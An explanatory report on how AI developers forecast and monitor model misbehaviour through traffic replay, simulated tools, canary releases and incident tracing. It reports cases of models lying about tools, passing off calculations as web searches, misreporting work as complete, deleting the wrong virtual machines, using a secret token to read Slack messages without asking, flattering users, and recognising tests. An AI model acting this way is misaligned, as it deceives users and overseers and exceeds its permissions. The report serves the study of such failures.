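Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. The penalty is smallest when p equals K/N. Errors on common behaviours usually add more to the penalty, so three behaviours largely decided the result. Replay forecast lying about tools better, but it was worse on fabricated facts by almost exactly as much. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search.

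Assuming no change worked well partly because GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2. Replay's forecast was closer in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the other 11. Assuming no change can never predict a new problem, and it would have missed that lies about tools tripled, which replay forecast almost exactly. However, replay also forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and its rate also tripled.

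Replay also estimated production rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline, because the researchers fitted a line for each category to only three earlier models to convert the prompts' failure rates into production rates.

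### Separating errors in the replay from changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because users start sending different messages. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The messages and the model were then the same as in production, so any difference in rates had to come from the replay environment or from chance. The total error is the product of two ratios:

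forecast / production rate = (forecast / own-replay rate) × (own-replay rate / production rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in production, 10 times when the model replays its own conversations, and 20 times when it replays the previous model's. The environment cuts the rate to a third, and the older conversations double it. The forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5 because these two larger errors partly cancel.

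The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay and the live service used different software to generate text. They have since fixed this mismatch.

This is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict its customers. But the small effect of using older conversations was measured only on neighbouring versions of one product. If the shop's new assistant can issue refunds and the old one could not, customers will send requests that the old logs don't contain. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works after such a change.

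Before a release, a tester can measure the environment error by replaying the old model's conversations through that same model and comparing the resulting rates with its known production rates. The effect of changed traffic can be measured only after the release. Using the most recent conversations should reduce this effect, because rates often varied more while a single model was in service than they did from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the system prompt, so the evidence for using recent data is only suggestive.

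### Finding failures that nobody had listed

Jayjader, a commenter on an online forum, quotes an OpenAI post that attributes GPT-5.1's calculator hacking to a training bug that accidentally rewarded superficial use of web tools. GPT-5.1 showed the behaviour when it answered messages replayed from old GPT-5 conversations. There would have been no reason to include it in an evaluation made from GPT-5's known failures.

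The only evidence that audits catch new failures is this one fairly common behaviour, which OpenAI's audit detected in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 production conversations found no new kind of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. To calculate what this rules out, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption is wrong, the audit could have missed a more common behaviour.

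Rarer failures need other methods. OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages, so one-in-10-million failures are far too rare to detect this way. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping separate tests for severe risks. They also suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling.

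### Whether the model notices the test

According to OpenAI, models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Replay should reduce the problem because the messages come from real users.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. They also had a monitor search the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, OpenAI's term for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor the model.

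| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment evaluations only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The conventional evaluations included coding tasks, competition mathematics and scenarios that give a model an incentive to cheat or deceive. Their format often made it clear that they were tests, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

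The first row measures how often a model classes a transcript as a test when asked. It doesn't show that the model would have thought of this unprompted. GPT-5.2 classed 99.9% of the competition mathematics transcripts as tests but reasoned about grading or monitoring in only 1.5% of them.

The comparison also left out the difficult prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its own evaluations use production traffic and don't have this problem, so the advantage may come from using real messages in general. The replay also used GPT-5.2's own conversations. A new model has to continue another model's text and might notice the change of style.

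### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work can be dangerous because its actions can take effect again. If a shop replayed last month's refund requests with its live payment system, it would refund customers twice. Using copies of every system would prevent this, but accurate copies are hard to make because files, websites and databases change constantly, and a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

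Williams and colleagues had another model write the tool results instead. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had four kinds of help:

- the original record, so that a repeated command could return the same result, including a temporary fault
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
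- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The original faults are worth reproducing because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

To measure realism, OpenAI showed a judge model the real ending of a task next to a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might see a difference, and a plausible tool result can still be wrong in a way that changes what the agent does next. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the replay and in the original tasks, which is more reassuring than the judge's results. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about" within the error bars.

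The original record is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is also when a tester most needs a realistic result. The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so the results may not hold for tasks that are harder to reconstruct.

Replay also starts from a history the old model helped create, so it can miss problems that build up from the new model's own earlier choices. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when their runs match real ones in length as well as content.

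### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replaced the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with one from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4.

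Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to detect a 30% change between two models.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For the dishonest and otherwise misaligned behaviours, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Some categories depend on the reasoning more than others. For example, OpenAI defines a fabricated fact as a claim that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise.

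Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in production. For six behaviours that they associate with agents, such as misreporting finished work, they report errors about 37 times those in other categories. The exact figure is doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all misaligned behaviours. But a gap is plausible, because about two thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and few of the chats resemble an agent's work.

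Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Their ranking was almost identical to the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, for the 11 models with Petri results. Sheahan and Carroll warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

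### Results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI has since used replay in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company replayed ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 through both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing two replays, rather than a replay with production, cancels out any environment error that affects both models equally.

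The replays predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. GPT-5.6 Sol also concealed uncertainty about 10% less often and misrepresented its work as complete about 30% less often. OpenAI found no calculator hacking or new kind of misalignment. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, without adjusting for the number of categories. If it tested about 20 categories, chance would produce up to two such changes on average, so some of these four changes may be noise.

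OpenAI checked the replay environment by comparing rates in GPT-5.5's replay with its rates in production. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts it had published before release, because it had since changed the replay system too much. A company can reduce this problem by keeping its old graders and running them on a sample of the new model's traffic.

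The card also describes a replay of OpenAI employees' coding work, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, although the rate was still low. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it wiped three others instead. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size, which supports the forecast. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on an older model's traffic.

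The same kind of replay gave more favourable results for GPT-6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol on internal Codex tasks.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks replayed | 54,218 | 50,319 |
| Serious flags, new model | 34 (0.063%) | 42 (0.083%) |
| Serious flags, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 (0.135%) | 66 (0.131%) |
| Reduction | 53% | 36% |
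| Evaluation awareness, new model | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Evaluation awareness, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The counts are small. If the flags are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the reduction runs from 30% to 69% for GPT-6 Astra and from 6% to 57% for GPT-6 Sol. So GPT-6 Astra very probably received fewer serious flags in this replay, while the result for GPT-6 Sol is less certain. Some types of flag became more common, including those for credential searches by GPT-6 Astra. In one example, while investigating duplicate notifications, it took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

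OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites the halving of serious flags as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned. But the flag rates come from a replay, and OpenAI cautions that internal coding work differs from what outside customers do.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem here than in the ChatGPT experiment. It appeared in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this removes only the cases where the awareness appeared in the written reasoning. OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which a judge model mistook the replayed version for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in production and in the replay. The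 realism test measures how well the judge can tell the two apart, which may differ from how well GPT-6 Astra can.

The grader also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from less revealing reasoning. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor would catch many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so any problems the grader missed are more likely to be subtle, such as an agent deliberately doing poor work.

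## Releasing to a small share of users first

Customers don't see the new model's answers during a replay, so it can't show how people will react to them. Companies often release a new version in stages for this reason, waiting at each stage until they have enough evidence to continue and returning users to the old version if something goes wrong.

| Stage | Who receives the new answers | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
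|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | Errors, delays and bad replies on today's traffic | How people respond |
| Canary release | Often about 1% of users | Crashes and large rises in known failures | Small changes and very rare failures |
| A/B test | A larger random group | Changes in what users prefer and how often they return | Harm that users don't notice or report |

### Shadow runs

Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes a shadow run, in which the service sends a copy of each live request to the new version. The old version still answers the customer, and the company stores the new version's answer for comparison. Unlike a replay, a shadow run uses current requests and can run on the servers that will host the new version. It can therefore reveal slow answers under load and the kind of software differences that OpenAI suspected of causing its largest replay errors.

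Shadow-testing tools for ordinary software check whether the new version's responses differ from the old version's. With a generative model, most answers will differ in wording even if nothing is wrong. A tester can send some requests to the old version twice to see how much its answers vary, and have a grader score both versions' answers.

Microsoft lists "zero impact" on production among the advantages, but that holds only if the two versions are properly separate. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for software engineers, warns that a shared cache can distort the results. If the old version has just looked up a product, for example, the new one may find the answer in the cache and seem faster than it is.

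Agents need the same care in a shadow test as in a replay. If the software stops a shadow copy of the shop's refund agent from sending money, the copy gets no real confirmation, and the rest of its run may be unrealistic.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk clinical uses, because staff can check the answers before anyone acts on them. But the customer's next message responds to the old version's answer, so a shadow run, like a replay, can test only one reply at a time. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with engineers, found that shadow runs could not replace the later stages. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024), reported that engineers personally reviewed the results before moving a model to the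 next stage, even when the model was retrained automatically.

### Canary releases

A canary release gives the new version to a small group of real users while everyone else, the control group, keeps the old one. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* puts the usual share at 1% or less and describes the aim as finding obvious harm, such as crashes and jumps in errors.

The company has to track the two groups separately. In Google's example, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The error rate for the whole service is 1%, which may look like ordinary noise, but the 20% rate in the canary group clearly shows a fault. Google also advises against comparing the service before and after a change, because a difference between Sunday and Monday may come from the users rather than the new version.

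For a chat service, it makes sense to assign each user, rather than each request, to one version of the model. Otherwise the new model may write one reply and the old model the next, and nobody can tell which of them caused the conversation to go wrong.

Canaries work well for ordinary software. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases at the company in the third quarter of 2025. Crashes are easy to detect, but a generative model can return a harmful answer as quickly as a good one and without an error code. A canary for such a model therefore needs a grader as well as the usual technical measures. Even then it can miss faults, as Anthropic found when some problems with Claude went undetected in its canary groups.

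### How long a canary has to run

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, and a new version raises the rate of one kind of failure from one to three per 100,000 requests. The canary group makes 1% of the requests, or 100,000 a day, so the company should expect one failure a day in that group at the old rate and three at the new one. Those counts are too close to tell apart, since an average of one a day will often produce two or three by chance.

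If failures are independent and rare, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With μ failures expected, the probability of at least k is:

P(at least k) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) μ^j / j!, with j running from 0 to k − 1

The company can use this formula to choose an alarm level that rarely goes off at the old rate.

| Days | Expected at the old rate | Expected at the new rate | Alarm at | False alarms | Rise caught |
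|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 failures | 2% | 35% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 failures | 2% | 55% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 9 failures | 2% | 84% |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 14 failures | 1% | 96% |

After four days, an alarm set at nine failures has about an 84% chance of detecting the rise. The canary group will have had 12 failures on average, eight more than with the old version. Releasing to everyone at once would have caused about 1,200 in that time. The company could also give the new version 10% of the traffic and get a clearer result in one day, but with about 30 failures instead of 12.

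The number of requests matters more than the percentage of traffic or the number of hours. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. For the service with 10 million requests a day, 5% for two days is a million requests, enough to detect the rise in this example. A shop with 10,000 requests a day would collect at most 2,000 and expect no failures of this kind at either rate.

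The calculation assumes that the company knows the old rate, that failures are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. The next table shows what happens when one of these assumptions is false and the four-day alarm is still set at nine failures.

| What goes wrong | False alarms | Rise caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 84% |
| A change in traffic doubles both versions' rates | 41% | over 99% |
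| Failures come in groups of three | 15% | 76% |
| The grader misses half the failures | under 0.1% | 15% |

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic can shift during the comparison. A control group that runs at the same time helps, but if it is only as large as the canary group, its failure count is uncertain too. The expected result would be 12 failures against four. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that lopsided about 4% of the time, which is too often for an alarm meant to be wrong 2% of the time. The other 99% of the service gives a much more precise baseline if the company grades a large sample of it.

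A customer who gets a bad answer might try again twice and produce three failures instead of one. Counting affected customers instead of failed requests mostly solves this. Mistaken flags are harder to handle. If the grader wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000, it adds about 40 flags in four days, and the company has to distinguish 44 flags from 52. People then need to read the flagged answers, as in tests before release.

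Suppose a company monitors 20 kinds of failure, and each has an alarm with a 2% chance of going off when a release is harmless. If the alarms are independent, about a third of harmless releases will set off at least one. The company can raise the alarm thresholds to reduce false alarms, but it then needs a longer trial to detect the same increase in failures.

### A/B tests, waiting periods and rollback

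An A/B test also gives two versions to different users at random, but its usual purpose is to detect smaller differences in ordinary behaviour. Suppose 40% of users come back the next day. With 100,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so a half-point rise would stand out from chance variation. The same test might include only a few people who suffer a rare harm.

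*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text on training systems by trial and error, recommends starting with shadow runs for most safety-critical network systems and using canaries and A/B tests only after engineers have limited the risk. The text distinguishes the two approaches by whether the new system's decisions take effect. In a shadow run they do not, so users are not exposed to them.

A waiting period gives problems time to appear before the next stage. A full week covers weekdays and weekends. Google notes that some faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial in quiet hours can miss them. The trial also has to last longer than the tasks it covers. If an agent takes two days to finish a project, a one-day canary ends before anyone can tell whether the projects turn out well.

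If the company finds a problem, it can send users back to the old version. *Canary Release*, a description of the method for software developers, gives this as the rollback strategy. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds that the code, data pipelines and model must have matching versions. For an assistant, the company may also have to restore the old system prompt and check any notes the new model saved about users. A rollback can't recover money an agent has sent or undo a decision someone made on bad advice.

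### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had passed most of these checks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Excessive agreement or praise of this kind is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

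OpenAI's evaluations before the release generally looked good, as did the A/B tests. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI A/B tested several candidates and that the winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures than to the testers' impressions.

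The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

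The old version was a flawed baseline. OpenAI returned to GG, an update from late March, but chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG could therefore show only how much worse HH was, so a company also needs a fixed standard that both versions have to meet.

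Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try a model early and give direct feedback.

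OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows some of these changes in use. On a fixed set of conversations that could provoke flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, OpenAI this time measured sycophancy itself as well as users' opinions of it, by grading a random sample of answers. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

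### Did the problem need millions of users to appear?

OpenAI concluded from the incident that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. That is true in general, but flattery in this update was neither rare nor hard to provoke. The company had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, and testers who chatted with the model noticed something wrong. However, OpenAI had no release evaluation for flattery. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

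*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies contradicted that judgement in 51% of cases. A fairly small test can measure behaviour this common. If an update raised the rate of such replies from 30% to 50%, a test with 200 posts for each version would show a difference of about four standard errors.

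Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests", but also asks what those tests would have shown. One score might not have been enough. The small public test syco-bench measures flattery in four ways, including whether a model sides with the user in an argument and whether it plays along with delusions. The four results are only weakly related, so a model can pass one part and fail another. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that memory makes testing harder still, because testers would need to invent users with many different histories.

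A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues compared flattering answers about personal conflicts with more critical ones. People rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict; in the live-chat experiment, that willingness was 10% lower than with the critical model. The extra return visits that counted in HH's favour could therefore have been a result of its flattery.

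### Effects that a short trial misses

Some harm does need more time or more people to become visible. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy praise on the first day and gradually stop asking friends for advice, but a two-day trial would record only the enjoyment.

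Longer studies can find such patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe work by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. A company could separate the two explanations by keeping a random group on the old version for several months after a release and comparing their wellbeing, as well as their usage, with that of people on the new version.

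A model is also harder to withdraw once users have formed long relationships with it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that users should get at least several months' notice unless a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Withdrawing a model after a year may hurt people who have come to depend on it, and rolling it back after two days avoids most of this difficulty.

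An average can hide a problem that affects only a small group of users, even in a long trial. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a test group of 100,000. If a new version raised that number to 84, a 20% increase, the difference from a control group of the same size would be only slightly more than one standard error. An average can also hide problems that are concentrated in certain topics. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A company that expects a particular group to be at risk should sample more of that group's conversations and report the results separately.

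### Early access and testing on the public

The case for wider early access is that no group of employees resembles the public. After the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and it promised more ways for users to test models before release. Volunteers can describe a problem in words, while an A/B test may record only a thumbs-up or a return visit. A single clear complaint can lead a company to look for a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

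Volunteers are less useful than a random sample of users for estimating how common a problem is. People who sign up for early access are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than other users, and people in a mental health crisis may not sign up at all. However, people in a random sample may not know they are taking part in a test.

The objection is that the company gets the evidence while users bear the risk. A small percentage can also be a large number of people. A 1% canary for a service with 500 million weekly users includes 5 million people, and if 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 3,500. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Not all of these cases were connected with the April update. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on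 policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

A company that releases a model to everyone without first testing it on a small share of users puts every user in an uncontrolled trial. This is a good reason to use a canary, but only for problems that remain after other tests. Flattery was a known risk, and OpenAI could have measured it with a fixed evaluation or a replay, without showing users the new answers. Where serious harm is still possible, a company has good reason to ask for volunteers, tell them what might go wrong and let them return to the old version at any time.

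## Monitoring production and tracing reported failures

After a full release, a company usually has few users left on the old version to compare with, so it needs records showing when a fault began and which requests it affects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released faults that their tests missed. The companies learned of these faults largely from users, and some took weeks or months to trace.

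### What to record

Questions and answers alone are rarely enough to explain a fault. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong amount, an engineer can't tell from its final message whether the price tool returned an old price or the model misread a correct one.

| What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness and system prompt | Whether the fault began with an update |
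| Settings, such as temperature | Whether the fault affects only some settings |
| Route, server and type of chip | Whether the fault affects only some machines |
| Full input and tool results | Whether a replay reproduces the fault |
| Grades for a random sample of answers | Whether a known failure has become more common |
| User reports, linked to the requests | Whether there are failures the grader doesn't recognise |
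| A dated list of all changes, even routine ones | What changed just before the reports began |

The graded sample needs to be random because complaints come only from people who noticed a problem and reported it. The small set of requests that testers run daily to catch model updates is also useful here, because a drop in its score can't be caused by users asking harder questions.

### How to trace a fault

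A good first step is to split the reports by version, platform and date. Suppose a million people use a service each day and 1,000 of them normally complain. A new fault affects 1% of users and triples their chance of complaining. The total rises by only 20, less than the usual day-to-day variation of about 32. But if the affected users are exactly those on one type of server, that group will send about 30 complaints instead of the usual 10, a rise that chance would almost never produce. The tester has to compare complaints per user in each group, since the platform with the most complaints may just have the most users.

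A tester who splits the reports in a hundred ways will find a few odd patterns by chance, so the tester next tries to reproduce the fault by resending the saved input several times with the same version, settings and tool results. If the fault never appears, the replay may lack some condition of the live service, such as how the request was routed or which other requests were batched with it.

Once the fault appears in replays, the tester can undo recent changes one at a time and replay the case after each. A single good answer is weak evidence that undoing a change fixed the fault. If the fault appeared in 20% of replays, the tester needs 14 clean replays in a row before luck becomes an unlikely explanation (0.8^14 is about 4%), and if it appeared in 1%, about 300.

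If two recent changes each cause the same symptom, undoing only one leaves the symptom in place, and the tester may wrongly rule out both. It is safer to undo all the recent changes, check that the symptom has gone, and then restore them one by one.

Finally, the tester adds a test for the fault and runs it on both the faulty and repaired versions. If the faulty version passes, the test does not detect the fault.

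Three published investigations show how hard it can be to trace reported failures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the company's servers in 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit in ChatGPT.

| Fault | Time until a fix | Main reason testing missed it |
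|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Conditions absent, and rare at first |
| Stray characters in answers | 8 days | Not measured |
| Best token sometimes dropped | About 10 days or more, depending on the model | Conditions absent |
| Lower default effort | 34 days | Tests detected the loss, but the company misjudged it |
| Reasoning lost in resumed sessions | 15 days | Conditions absent |
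| Limit on the length of messages | 4 days | Not measured |
| Mentions of goblins | At least five months | Not measured |

### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and offers it through its own service and those of Amazon and Google. It normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also check some answers by hand and release each change to a small canary group first. In August 2025, three faults passed these checks.

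The first began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. These servers were meant for an upcoming option that would accept up to a million tokens of input, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On August 29, a routine change to the load balancing system, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

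This would have been hard to detect with ordinary evaluations. Suppose the model solves 70% of tasks on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then lower the average score by 0.16 percentage points. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 software repairs, detecting such a drop would take about 1,400 rounds of each version. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the drop would be 3.2 points, and four rounds would be enough. A tester who knew which server had handled each request could see the 20-point gap clearly by grading only 200 similar requests from each type of server, since the gap would be about four standard errors.

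Even 1,400 rounds of testing would have found nothing if the test requests never passed through the production routing. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its true production systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier evaluations mostly did not cover the routing.

The complaints were confusing because some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. This happened because the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's platform and was under 0.0004% on Google's, so breaking the data down by platform would have pointed to Anthropic's own service.

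On August 25, a configuration error on servers using Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might have an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on September 2. Benchmarks can miss such errors because an answer with one stray word may still be correct. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Counting unexpected characters is a much more direct test, and Anthropic has added such a test to its release process.

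The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. This happened because parts of the calculation used different number formats and ranked different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the underlying cause. Removing it exposed another bug in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. At certain batch sizes, this method returned completely wrong results.

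This bug could remove the most probable token even when it was far ahead, whereas an ordinary lack of batch invariance matters mainly when two tokens are almost tied. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and the bug depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated the operation in a short program that gave correct results on CPUs and wrong ones on TPUs. They then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

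A benchmark will miss such a bug if it runs at a batch size that does not trigger it. It would be more reliable to test the operation directly by checking, at every batch size in use, that the candidate list contains the highest-scoring token.

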